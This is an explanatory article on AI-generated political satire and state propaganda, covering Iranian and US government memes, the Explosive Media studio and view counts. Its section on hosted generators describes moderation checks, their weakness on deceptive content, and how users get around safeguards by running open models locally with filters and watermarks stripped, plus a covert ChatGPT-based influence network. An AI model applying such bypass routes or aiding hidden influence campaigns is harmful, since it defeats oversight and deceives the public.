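# Political satire and state propaganda in AI image and video generation

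## What are political satire and state propaganda, and how does a generator meet them?

Political satire ridicules people or institutions to criticise them. State propaganda is persuasive material that a government makes, pays for, directs or adopts to serve its aims. It can be true or false, solemn or funny. Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture or a clip. People use them to make both satire and propaganda, and the results can look exactly alike.

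Three people could type the same sentence into an image generator and get the same cartoon of a president as a toddler, crying on the floor over trade tariffs. The first is a student who wants to amuse friends. The second is an embassy's press officer, who posts it under the embassy's name. The third runs a hidden network and passes it to dozens of fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens.

Real cases come close to all of this. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, searched TikTok and Instagram under tags such as #trump and #zelensky and found so many leaders shown as children that they listed "infantilization" as a type of AI satire. In April 2025, a cartoon of Donald Trump throwing a tantrum over tariffs spread on X as the work of the Chinese embassy in Washington. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, did not find it on the embassy's account,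 and the embassy denied posting it, though it had posted other cartoons about tariffs that month. Morrow, in *Iran continues to mock Trump with AI*, described a clip from Tehran's wartime propaganda in which a Lego-style Trump cries on his bedroom floor. On hidden networks, OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) covers a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users requested cartoons of Trump. X accounts that were likely fake then posted the cartoons.

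### A form, and a sponsor with a purpose

Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, argues that satire is a genre with two purposes, to critique and to entertain, and that neither wholly serves the other. By critique, Declercq means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is wrong with it. Jokes that only amuse do not qualify, so Declercq does not count the BBC panel show *Mock the Week* as satire. Under this strict definition, the crying toddler is satire only if it makes a point, for instance that the tariffs are a tantrum and not a policy. In everyday usage, satire more loosely means ridicule in order to criticise. This looser sense is easier to apply to a generator because a prompt seldom explains the joke.

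Parody and caricature are easily confused with satire. Parody imitates a particular person, work or style for comic or critical effect, as when a fake president sings new words to an old pop song. Caricature exaggerates someone's features or habits while keeping the person recognisable. The toddler is a caricature and probably satire. It would also be parody if it mimicked, say, the president's way of talking.

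*Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines propaganda as "the intentional manipulation of beliefs to achieve political ends" and adds that not all of it is false. The paper distinguishes propaganda from misinformation, which misleads whether or not anyone meant it to, and from disinformation, which is designed to deceive. Propaganda can spread either or neither. For example, it can promote true facts so that people overlook others. The definition doesn't require a government, so a party or a lobby can make propaganda too.

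An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion among a target audience, often with hidden sponsors or fake accounts. OpenAI describes the covert ones it found in 2026 as attempts "to manipulate a legitimate debate". The people who run such an operation are state-linked actors if they work for a government or with its money or direction, openly or not. The strength of the evidence for that link varies widely between cases.

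A work can be both satire, which is a form, and state propaganda, which is defined by its sponsor and purpose. Declercq's example of morally rotten satire is *Die Brennessel*, the Nazis' anti-Semitic magazine, which set out to critique and entertain. If satire requires moral commitment, a contractor who draws the toddler for a fee and has no opinion about tariffs may produce only an imitation of it. Neither a viewer nor an automatic check could tell the difference from the drawing.

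A state can also turn someone else's finished work into propaganda by posting it, without using a generator itself. In April 2026 Iran's embassy in South Africa posted an AI video of Trump singing about a naval blockade. Mouriquand (2026), in *Content warfare, AI slop and 80s French hits*, treated the video as part of Iran's trolling and did not name its maker. NDTV's *Trump AI Video* and EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* both credit Snicklink, whom EBU Spotlight identifies as a German AI comedy creator. Snicklink responded to the embassy with a new clip in which Trump complains about the reposting.

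### Four properties that people run together

Political images can differ in four separate ways: whether a reasonable viewer could take the image for a record of a real event, whether it asserts something false, who is behind it, and whether that source is hidden. The word "deepfake" tends to obscure these differences. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 peer-reviewed papers. Deceptive intent appeared in 94.7% of them, and only 16.7% discussed any use that was not deceptive (a paper could count under both). In the usual academic sense, then, calling the toddler cartoon a deepfake implies that it is deceptive.

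An AI image can look like a photograph without being believable, as when it puts a president's face on a toddler's body. Stanusch and colleagues coded the top 30 search results for a set of hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Over 80% of the AI content imitated the look of a photograph or film, but they judged most of the satire of leaders highly implausible as a record of anything real.

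Whether a video is false depends partly on the words that accompany it. Stanusch and colleagues traced a TikTok video of a nuclear-like explosion to a YouTube channel whose owner had plainly disclosed that it was AI-made. Someone else had reposted the same clip with a new caption that presented it as real footage from Iran. A cartoon can also make a factual allegation, true or false, without looking real. An account with ties to the network that OpenAI investigated posted a cartoon that included an image of the Philippine president taking drugs.

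The last two properties are who asked for the content and whether they hide it. An embassy that posts under its own name is an overt source, and a network of invented citizens is a covert one. But a hidden source need not be a state, since many students post under pseudonyms. The three toddlers in the opening example do not differ in believability or falsity. They differ only in these last two properties, and neither is visible in the cartoon.

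### What people in Taiwan and India were making

The most detailed fieldwork on these uses is *Generative Propaganda*, by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025). They held 55 interviews with 72 people, 64 hours in all, around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make the content. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked the politician.

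| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Soft fakes, such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing | Auth fakes, which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | Deep roasts, such as two opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

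The bottom right cell was a small subset of what the interviewees had seen, though defenders in both places had expected it to dominate. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and obvious fakes were good enough for that. One political consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said he deliberately made an image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, and that the message got through anyway. Creators also feared being arrested and losing a reputation that earned them money, and an obvious fake reduces both risks.

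"Small subset" is an impression from interviews, not a count. People who deceive for a living have good reason to decline an interview, and the fieldwork predates the latest generators. But a count from a later election supports the same conclusion. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and flagged 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes. They found most of these benign or not political, so they were using "deepfake" more broadly than Daepp and colleagues do. Harmful deepfakes drew 0.1% of all views on X, although realistic fabrications got more engagement than the rest.

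The taxonomy doesn't distinguish images by sponsor, so the student's, the embassy's and the network's toddler cartoons are all deep roasts. "Hidden" in the table refers only to the use of AI. The study discusses states as actors, but its observations of them come only from Taiwan, where the researchers interviewed no creators. Its account of state use therefore comes from the people trying to detect it.

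### How a hosted generator handles a request

A hosted generator runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. OpenAI has published enough to show how one handles a request. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers its image generator. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) and *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) cover Sora, a video product that the company closed in April 2026.

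1. The user signs in to an account. The developer can see the language of the prompts, the network address (or the fact that a VPN, a relay service, disguises it) and, on a paid service, a payment account. Even a small fee matters: Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell off once it charged a dollar a month, because payment tied users to a name. None of this shows who employs the user.

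2. A language model compares the prompt with the company's policy and can refuse before any drawing starts. A further monitor checks the text again, along with any photo the user has uploaded. The developer sees a request for a president as a crying toddler, in the same words whoever sent it.

3. The generator makes the picture or clip. The developer now has the content as well as the request, but knows nothing more about the requester.

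4. The monitor inspects the result before the user sees it. For video, Sora's checks covered a number of frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. These checks can find gore or nudity in the output. They are much weaker on deception, and OpenAI concedes that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

5. The system attaches provenance marks, which show that the file is AI-made. ChatGPT images carry signed metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Many Sora videos also had a visible moving watermark with the creator's name. After that the user downloads the file, and the caption, the posting account and the audience are all out of the developer's sight.

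6. Later, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse across an account's history, and the company can suspend the account. The image system card describes this step for biological risks in particular. Sora's describes it for misuse in general.

A provenance mark identifies the tool but usually not the person who used it. When EBU Spotlight examined an anti-Trump video that an Iranian embassy had shared, the SynthID detector showed that at least part of it was made with Google's tools. The logo on the video belonged to a meme account that sells merchandise.

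OpenAI tested its image checks on prompts written to provoke violations. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 90.4% of the political prompts produced a harmless picture, the checks blocked 9.2%, and 0.35% produced a forbidden picture that the checks missed. Because the test used only adversarial prompts, these figures don't measure how often the system refuses legitimate jokes. The Sora 2 tests also included benign material, and 98.67% of it got through in the political persuasion category.

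Account review is the only step with a real chance of separating the student from the network, as the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts show. Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese through VPNs and ordered short comments in bulk, in several languages. They also asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, the sort of work a police office would want. One user called the social media accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. They wanted the cartoons to show only Trump, with no imagery of China or Xi Jinping. A student might easily ask for that too, but it looked suspicious given the users' other requests and behavior, and because the output then appeared on X accounts that seemed fake. Even with this evidence, OpenAI could say only that the accounts were likely supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests. It could not establish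 which institution, if any, the operators worked for.

### A model on the user's own computer

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A user who runs one on their own computer needs no account with the developer, and the prompts never leave the machine, so the developer has no account history to review. The user can also remove any filter or watermark in the software. The developer therefore makes its last real decisions, about what to train on and whether to publish, before anyone enters a prompt.

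Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they got around hosted models' safeguards this way, and that easier-to-use software built on open models then spread to people with less skill. A government with a few competent engineers has the same option. The operators of the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts still used ChatGPT.

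## How have governments used generated mockery?

Most of the well-documented cases come from Iran and the United States, and nearly all date from 2025 or 2026. The Iranian government is a customer of a studio that calls itself independent. Officials of both countries post mockery under official names, and both governments have used finished jokes by people who never worked for them. The person who writes the prompt may therefore be a contractor, a government employee or a comedian with no connection to the government.

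### A studio with a government customer

Explosive Media, a team of fewer than ten people in Tehran, uses AI to make rap videos with Lego-style figures. In one clip that the BBC described, Donald Trump falls through a whirlwind of documents from the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some of the clips make false claims about real events, although the figures are obviously not real. One shows Iranian troops capturing a downed American pilot, whom US special forces rescued on 4 April 2026, according to US officials. Others show missiles destroying recognisable power stations and airports around the Gulf, most of which had suffered only limited damage. The studio has also depicted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking blood. Its spokesman told the BBC that the videos were "anti-Zionist" and not antisemitic.

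RRM Canada's *Explosive Media* gives the fullest account of the origins of the studio of the same name. RRM (Rapid Response Mechanism) Canada is a government unit that tracks foreign information operations. The studio appeared on Telegram and Instagram on 25 June 2025 with one-minute Farsi videos, presented by human hosts, about that month's twelve-day war with Israel. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week after American and Israeli strikes began a new war, the studio switched to English and Lego-style figures. Within twelve hours, state-controlled accounts, including Russia's RT and Iran Radio PS, were boosting the first clip on X. The studio then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Spotify and several other platforms, but kept making Farsi videos for Telegram. Iranian government accounts had posted cruder Lego-style videos before the studio did, according to Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran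 Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026).

RRM Canada bases its case for a link to the state on one man, who hosts more than twenty of the Farsi videos, including the earliest. On 17 March 2026 Explosive Media's Instagram account listed a collaborator on a Lego video, which requires the collaborator's approval. The analysts thought this person strongly resembled the host. In June 2024 the collaborator worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, who was running for president and lost. Jalili represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025, the month the studio launched, the same man appeared on one of Jalili's Telegram accounts and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. RRM Canada thinks it likely that Jalili or his associates agreed to this.

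The analysts concluded from this that the studio is "likely linked" to Jalili. In their summary, they go further and say they have "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. It consists of a shared associate, whom the analysts identified partly by his appearance and whose surname they spell in two ways, and a promotion on a politician's channel. It includes no contract, payment or instruction. A former campaign worker could start such a studio without orders from anyone.

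The studio denied any connection. Its representative told The New Yorker that it was a "student-led media team" with "no government. No military. No state TV" (Word in Black, 2026). The studio also asked its audience for donations in cryptocurrency.

The spokesman, who goes by "Mr Explosive", gave up that denial in April 2026 in an interview for the BBC podcast *Top Comment*. He first denied working for the government, then admitted under further questioning that it was a "customer". He had already told the journalists in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. He added that it was "honourable to work for the homeland".

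The spokesman's admission is much better evidence than the Canadian analysis, because the studio had every reason to hide it. It makes Explosive Media a state-linked actor, at least for the commissioned work. But "customer" is vague, and he did not say which videos officials had paid for, how much of the studio's income those officials provided, or whether anyone in government approved the scripts.

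The studio was also uploading video constantly while the government had cut off most Iranians' internet access. Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS argued in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) that anyone with enough bandwidth for this must be "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Mr Explosive partly confirmed this, telling the BBC that he used "journalist internet" granted by the government. His access shows that officials wanted the studio online, or at least tolerated it, but not that they chose the jokes.

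The studio has since returned to its original claim of independence, which one of the makers repeated in an interview promoted by the Chinese state channel CGTN on 30 November 2026. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report on the interview, contrasted this claim with the BBC and Canadian findings. The maker said the studio earns money from music sales and licensing, and claimed that a member of the US military donates part of his monthly salary. Even if all of that is true, the studio could still have a government customer. Iran's state broadcaster also remains keen on the studio. Press TV published *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) two days after the CGTN promotion.

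A video's Lego style is not evidence that a government sponsored it. RRM Canada found a growing number of copycats, and by July 2026 news outlets were crediting different makers with videos on the same subjects. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* attributed Lego videos about Loomer, a right-wing American commentator, and other pro-Israel figures to Explosive Media. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Post story, credited Lego videos about Loomer and the death of Senator Lindsey Graham to an American nurse in Milwaukee. The studio and the nurse may have made separate videos on the same news, or one outlet may have named the wrong maker. In either case, the nurse had already told RT in April that he made pro-Iranian Lego clips, and he has no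 known government client.

An artist's closeness to a government is also weak evidence that the government commissioned the work. In May 2026 the pro-war Russian singer Yaroslav Dronov, known as Shaman, released a music video, labelled as AI-generated, in which deepfakes of exiled Kremlin critics sing his patriotic song as a choir. In a post quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pro-war singer releases AI music video showing exiled opposition figures* (2026), Shaman said that these people speak against Russia for money abroad, but in his video "they sing for Russia for free". The headline of Calvez (2026), *Kremlin-backed artist uses AI deepfakes and stirs controversy*, suggests state sponsorship, but the article supports this only with Shaman's appearances at government events and his public backing for the war. The Insider reported that the production centre of his producer, Igor Matvienko,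 received a presidential grant of 28.7 million roubles, but the grant was for an opera project. This evidence shows that Shaman supports the government, but not that the government paid for or ordered the video.

### Embassies under their own names

Iran's diplomats have posted mockery without hiding who they are. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) studied about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats and officials for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation. It compared the 50 days before the war with the first 50 days of it. Posts rose from roughly 10,500 to 40,000, and their tone changed from formal statements to trolling. The researchers read posts by hand to see how the accounts used satire and AI, but published no count of either. Some of the best-known jokes didn't require AI. When Trump demanded that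 Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys", and the embassy in South Africa suggested looking under the flowerpot.

The AI videos were often replies as well. In April 2026, Trump posted an AI image that appeared to show him as Jesus healing a patient. The embassy in Tajikistan answered with a video that animated the image, in which Jesus flies in behind Trump and strikes him down into a fiery pit. It was the embassies' most viewed post in the period. In May, the embassy in Hungary shared a clip of Trump failing to steer a miniature vehicle resembling a Tesla Cybertruck through a cramped passage. ThePrint's *Iran mocks Trump's 'attempt to pass through Strait of Hormuz'* (2026) explained the passage as a metaphor for the strait.

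Much of this is simple insult, but one animated clip makes a serious point about a missile strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed 168 people, mostly children, according to local officials. Trump at first said that Iran might be responsible, but a US military investigation later found that an American Tomahawk had hit the school because of a targeting error. In the clip, reporters crowd around Trump and ask why he attacked the school. This comes close to satire even in Declercq's strict sense, since it makes a moral accusation supported by facts. The New Daily's *Iran and China troll Trump with mocking memes* (2026) says only that the clip was "said to have originated" from Iran's embassy in China. If the embassy did make it, the clip is also state propaganda, but that doesn't make the accusation any less fair.

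Other embassy videos present conspiracy theories as jokes. A second one from Tajikistan shows Epstein's head taking over Trump's body and depicts Netanyahu as having tapes that could ruin the president. EBU Spotlight, the verification network that traced the "Blockade" song, noted that nobody has produced evidence that such tapes exist.

Anyone can buy a blue badge on X, so EBU Spotlight checked the accounts behind these posts against a list on the Iranian foreign ministry's website, and they matched. An overt post shows which government chose the content, but it may not reveal who made it, because the embassies reshare so much. A clip that the embassy in Bulgaria posted on 16 April, in which Netanyahu makes Trump dance on command, bore the logo of Mujtaba Arts, a self-described "AI visual artist". A mock campaign logo that the embassy in Thailand posted, which read "Trump $20.28 per gallon",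 had been circulating on American social media since March.

Iran's diplomats were partly copying the US government they were mocking. The White House had already posted footage of real American attacks spliced with clips from films and video games (Euronews, 2026).

### The White House and its memes

Two news organisations have counted Trump's AI posts. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 36 on his Truth Social account between the inauguration and 23 October 2025. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 (a third) degraded his opponents and 3 reinforced his message on an issue. The White House's X account had made at least 14 more AI posts. The article lists many of the posts but doesn't explain how PolitiFact decided that a picture was AI-made.

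The Financial Times published another count of Trump's AI posts in May 2026, in an article republished by The Irish Times. He had posted more than 2,700 times since January, and at least 75 of those posts appeared to contain AI-generated material. Fifty-seven of the 75 came in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April. The newspaper called its method "conservative" and likely to undercount, but did not describe it further or sort the posts into flattery and mockery. The 75 posts were under 3% of the total, so AI posts were a small part of the feed even with some undercounting. This count and the earlier one do not form a reliable trend line, because the two newsrooms may have had different standards for what looks like AI. The jump between April and May is more reliable because it comes from a single count.

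Neither count shows who made the images. PolitiFact found that some posts were reposts and that the origin of others was unclear. The Financial Times could not establish how much of the feed Trump writes himself. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that an assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts, some reworked from other people's accounts.

On 18 October 2025, as crowds marched in the "No Kings" protests against him, US President Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself in a crown, flying a jet and dumping brown sludge on the demonstrators. The video is obviously not news footage, and it makes no factual claim. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended it at a press conference, saying, "He is using satire to make a point." Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* quotes a post in which Steven Cheung, the White House communications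 director, described the video as Trump defecating on "these No Kings losers". The video ridicules the protesters, but it is thin as criticism because it gives no reason to think that they are wrong.

The sombrero video is more complicated because it combines an obvious joke with fabricated speech. Trump posted it on his personal feed on 29 September 2025, and White House accounts also used it. It shows Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in a sombrero and handlebar moustache while mariachi music plays, which many critics called racist. Beside him, a deepfaked Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, says that nobody likes Democrats any more. Tuquero described the clip as satirical packaging for the false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally. A reviewer who looked only for realism would have to judge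 the depictions of the two men differently.

The third post hardly resembles a cartoon. In January 2026 federal officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The account of Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong in tears. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, reported that Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, responded to criticism by writing that the "memes will continue". The White House had already used that line on X in July 2025.

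This picture was realistic but false, and it came from an official government account. People could prove the alteration quickly only because another part of the same government had published the original. A viewer would have to know the real photograph to find any joke in the picture. David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell, thought that calling the image a "meme" was an attempt to make it pass for one of the administration's earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, said that people who are always online would recognise the picture as a meme at once, but conceded that their grandparents might not, "because it looks real".

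The administration has defended its posts in several ways that are hard to reconcile. Johnson described the president as a satirist with a point to make. Trump himself usually says that a post was a joke and that someone else made it. When a reporter asked about an AI picture of him as pope, which the White House account had also posted, he said that "somebody did it in fun" and that he had nothing to do with it. In February 2026 he posted and then deleted a video that ended with a racist depiction of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. He said he hadn't seen the whole video and refused to apologise. Yet the White House told the Financial Times that Trump "communicates directly and authentically" with Americans through Truth Social and shares his thoughts there in real time. If so, it matters little who made the pictures, because he chose to publish them or let his staff do it in his name.

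The White House has also defended its posts on legal grounds, writing on X that "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes." The complaints about the Levy Armstrong picture were about deception, and hardly anyone had questioned the White House's right to post memes. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers, told Tuquero that humour provides cover because the president can always say that a post was "simply a joke, parody, or satire".

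### Jokes that a government took over

The "Blockade" song is the simplest case of a state adopting satire. Snicklink's video gives Trump big 1980s hair and a parody of the pop song "Voyage, voyage", with lines such as "I think soon I get impeachie." NDTV reported that Iran's embassy in South Africa posted it with a caption that continued the joke but didn't name Snicklink: "And today's popular music: 'Blockade' by Trump".

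The embassy posted the German comedian's video unchanged, so both posts mocked the same American president. The comedian was commenting on someone else's war, but the embassy spoke for one side in it, and the blockade in the song was of its own country's ports. That made the embassy's post state propaganda, though the original was not. In Snicklink's reply, Trump tells the embassy, "You people are not supposed to publish my video."

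Reposting also changed the meaning of the video "Trump Gaza". On 4 February 2025, Trump proposed that the United States move Palestinians out of Gaza, at least temporarily, and turn it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, two Israeli-born filmmakers in Los Angeles, chose the plan as their subject while testing a video tool from the company Arcana to see what they could finish in eight hours. The video shows Gaza with beach resorts and bearded dancers in bikinis. Dollar bills rain on Palestinian children, Trump and Netanyahu sip drinks shirtless, and a giant golden statue of Trump stands in the middle of the city.

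Vromen posted the video on his Instagram account and took it down after about three hours. About three weeks later, Trump posted it on Truth Social and Instagram, with no caption or credit. The makers say they don't know how it reached him. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood, but the makers say Gibson denied passing it on.

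Both men called the video satire. Avital wrote on Facebook that it was "Not commissioned, not endorsed – just S A T I R E," according to Eidelman, who wrote about the affair in the Israeli magazine Erev Rav. The post was gone the next day. The Jerusalem Post reported that Avital also called the plan a "megalomaniac idea". He told Reuters that AI should be banned for political purposes (*'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*).

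Their longest interview makes the matter less clear. In NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, Vromen said that Trump's proposal was, in his view, one of the few forward-looking ideas for the region, and that the Gaza in the video was a "gazillion times better than what it is right now". He said the pair had "mixed intentions", wanting both to react to astonishing news and to suggest that there might be a vision behind it. The dancers, he said, were there to mock Hamas. Since one of the two makers half agreed with the plan that the video exaggerates, it is doubtful that "Trump Gaza" was ever satire of Trump by Declercq's strict standard, which requires committed moral opposition. It was still satire in the everyday sense, since the golden statue is clearly ridiculous and Avital compared it to a dictator's monument.

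The makers also disagree about how well the satire worked before Trump found the video. Avital told the BBC that all the friends who first saw it understood that it was satire, according to Fortune (2025). Vromen told NBC that he took it off his Instagram page because some brands "didn't understand" the context.

The video lost most of its context on the president's page. It had no caption to suggest irony, and the plan it mocked was Trump's own. A White House spokeswoman had been defending that plan in earnest and calling Trump "a visionary". Viewers could reasonably take the resorts as a promise and the statue as a boast. Trump turned a joke about his plan into an advertisement for it, whereas the embassy had kept Snicklink's target. Avital attributed this to the nature of satire, which "depends what context you bring to it". Vromen said that they had never meant to be a "propaganda machine"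 and that Trump had stolen their work.

The practice continued in autumn 2026, when Trump shared an AI-generated cartoon by an X user called @DrClownPhD, as Gibbs (2026) reported on 9 November in *Trump shares animated AI video saying "Michelle Obama is a man"*. Trump had suggested that Dana White, the head of the fighting league UFC, could become his press secretary, which he later said was a joke. In the cartoon, White runs a press briefing where fighters attack the reporters. One fighter, a caricature of the heavyweight Josh Hokit, declares that Michelle Obama is a man, a false claim that the real Hokit had made at a White House event that summer. Gibbs reports no tie between the cartoonist and the White House.

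Anyone who runs a generator can learn the most from Arcana's part in "Trump Gaza". Arcana already knew the video's makers, because their studio and Arcana had both worked with Gibson on an earlier project. Checks on the users and the content would have found two filmmakers trying out a product and a video with a golden statue and dancers in bikinis. Arcana's chief executive, Jonathan Yunger, called the president's use of the video one of the most insane things he had ever seen. He still defended the artists' right to make it, and said of how such work is later used, "What people decide to do with that, you know, is up to them."

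## How many people does humorous influence content reach?

The most popular jokes by governments and state-linked actors have drawn millions of views each, and Explosive Media's Lego-style videos together drew at least 83 million in March 2026. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people those views represent. The larger figures in circulation, such as "a billion views" and "two billion impressions", mostly measure something other than jokes.

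A view is one display or play of a post, and an impression is one appearance on a screen, so a person who sees five clips adds five to either total. The main counts come from RRM Canada, Sikora and Bodnar, Livernoche and colleagues, and three other sources. The first is *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), a second study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The second is *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* by Cyabra, a company that detects online disinformation. The third is the White House's own claim, repeated in IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*.

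| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube | March 2026 | At least 83 million, "likely" 200 million |
| Sikora and Bodnar | All X posts from about 150 Iranian official accounts | 50 days before and 50 days after the war began | 55 million views before, 896 million after |
| ISD | X posts from two pro-Iranian networks, 41 accounts in all | 28 February to 27 March 2026 | Over 1 billion views |
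| Cyabra | A pro-Iranian campaign, largely fake war footage, on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 28 February to 23 March 2026 | Over 145 million views |
| White House, quoted by IBTimes UK | Its own war videos | "The past few days" | Over 2 billion impressions |
| Livernoche and colleagues | AI images in posts about Canada's election | 24 to 29 April 2025 | 0.5% of views on X |

### The Lego-style videos

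Only the Canadian estimate isolates mockery by a state-linked actor, and it is unclear whether it counts people or views. RRM Canada writes that at least 83 million "users" watched the videos, then calls the same 83 million "total views". The French edition also says "utilisateurs", so the word is not a translation error. "Views" is almost certainly right, because the graphs show total views and platforms generally tell outsiders how often a video has played, not how many different people played it. If viewers watched an average of five of the videos each, 83 million views would mean fewer than 17 million people. In December 2026, Gooya News still reported that 83 million users had each seen at least one video.

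RRM Canada raised its estimate to a "likely" 200 million users because platforms often removed the videos. YouTube, for instance, closed the studio's channel under its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams (The National, 2026). Removals are a good reason to think that 83 million is too low, but RRM Canada shows no calculation for the 200 million. If removals explain the whole gap, more than half of the views were on videos that had disappeared. The 83 million probably also leaves out X, which is missing from the graph's list of platforms. In May, The National wrote of "hundreds of millions of views" since the war began, without giving a source.

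About 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts with Russian or Iranian network addresses, though the 4.38% share given by RRM Canada works out nearer to 3.6 million. RRM Canada concludes that the two countries' state media helped to launch the videos but did little to keep them spreading. That may be true, but location is a poor test of state control. An Iranian embassy in Africa or a propagandist in Tehran using a VPN would not show up as Iranian. It is also unclear whether these accounts posted the videos or only watched them.

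Some people saw the clips through news outlets. GB News, a British channel, posted one on TikTok with text describing it as propaganda from Iranian state TV.

### Iran's official accounts

Sikora and Bodnar compared two equal periods, which makes their numbers easier to interpret. Views of the official accounts rose about sixteenfold after the war began. (The authors write "14-fold", but their own totals give 16.) The accounts also posted nearly four times as often, 40,000 posts against 10,500, so the fairer comparison is per post:

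| Average per post | Before the war | During the war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 5,200 | 22,400 | 4.3 times |
| Likes | 63 | 550 | 8.8 times |
| Comments | 18 | 22 | 1.2 times |

A fourfold rise is still large, but a small share of posts accounts for much of it. During the war, 200 posts passed a million views each, compared with two before the war. Those 200 were half a percent of the posts but drew at least 22% of the views. The average is therefore a poor guide to the usual embassy post, which probably reached far fewer people.

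The most viewed post was a video of Jesus striking Trump down, from the embassy in Tajikistan, with 24.1 million views. EBU Spotlight had recorded 23.4 million after just over two days, so nearly all the views came in that time. The "Blockade" song had 8.8 million views and 58,000 likes on the account of the embassy in South Africa. The embassy in Zimbabwe wrote a four-word reply about the Strait of Hormuz, "We've lost the keys", without needing AI. It had fewer views than the song (6.9 million) but more likes (over 93,000).

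The totals cover every post, including serious statements, so they don't measure how much of the growth came from humour. Six accounts each collected more likes during the war than all 150 had before it, but two of the six belong to Iran's foreign minister and the speaker of its parliament, whose statements were news anyway. The follower counts are better evidence that the jokes mattered. Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe gained more than 71,000 followers in the week after the keys joke and another asking Trump to move an 8 p.m. deadline to a more convenient hour, and few people looking for official war news would have started with that account.

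### A billion views and 145 million views

The "billion views" come from two networks on X that ISD named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. The first had 23 accounts and 772 million views in the war's first month, and the second had 18 accounts and 370 million. Most of the accounts posed as news outlets. They regularly posted false or AI-generated war reports, such as fake footage of captured American soldiers. Verified4War alone drew more than 43 million views with a rumour that Netanyahu had died.

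Several Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS. ISD found no other sign that a state backed either network and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or were promoting a cause. RRM Canada cites ISD's article for the claim that "Iran's broader AI-driven operations", including Minecraft and Pixar-style cartoons, likely passed a billion views, but the article does not contain that finding.

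The networks had some connection with humour. Verified4War reposted Lego-style clips, and a few of its accounts had names like "Kim Jong Un Parody", probably, ISD thought, to get around X's rule against impersonation. ISD concluded that the networks aimed to amuse people rather than deceive them, but that is hard to reconcile with the fake missile strikes and the false report of a prime minister's death.

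The article *L.O.S.E.R, Epstein Affair, Make Iran Great Again* credits its figure of 145 million views to Cyabra, but only further down from where the figure first appears. It opens with a Clemson University study of 62 Iranian accounts, says in the next sentence that "the videos" had passed 145 million views, and then describes a Lego-style rap video.

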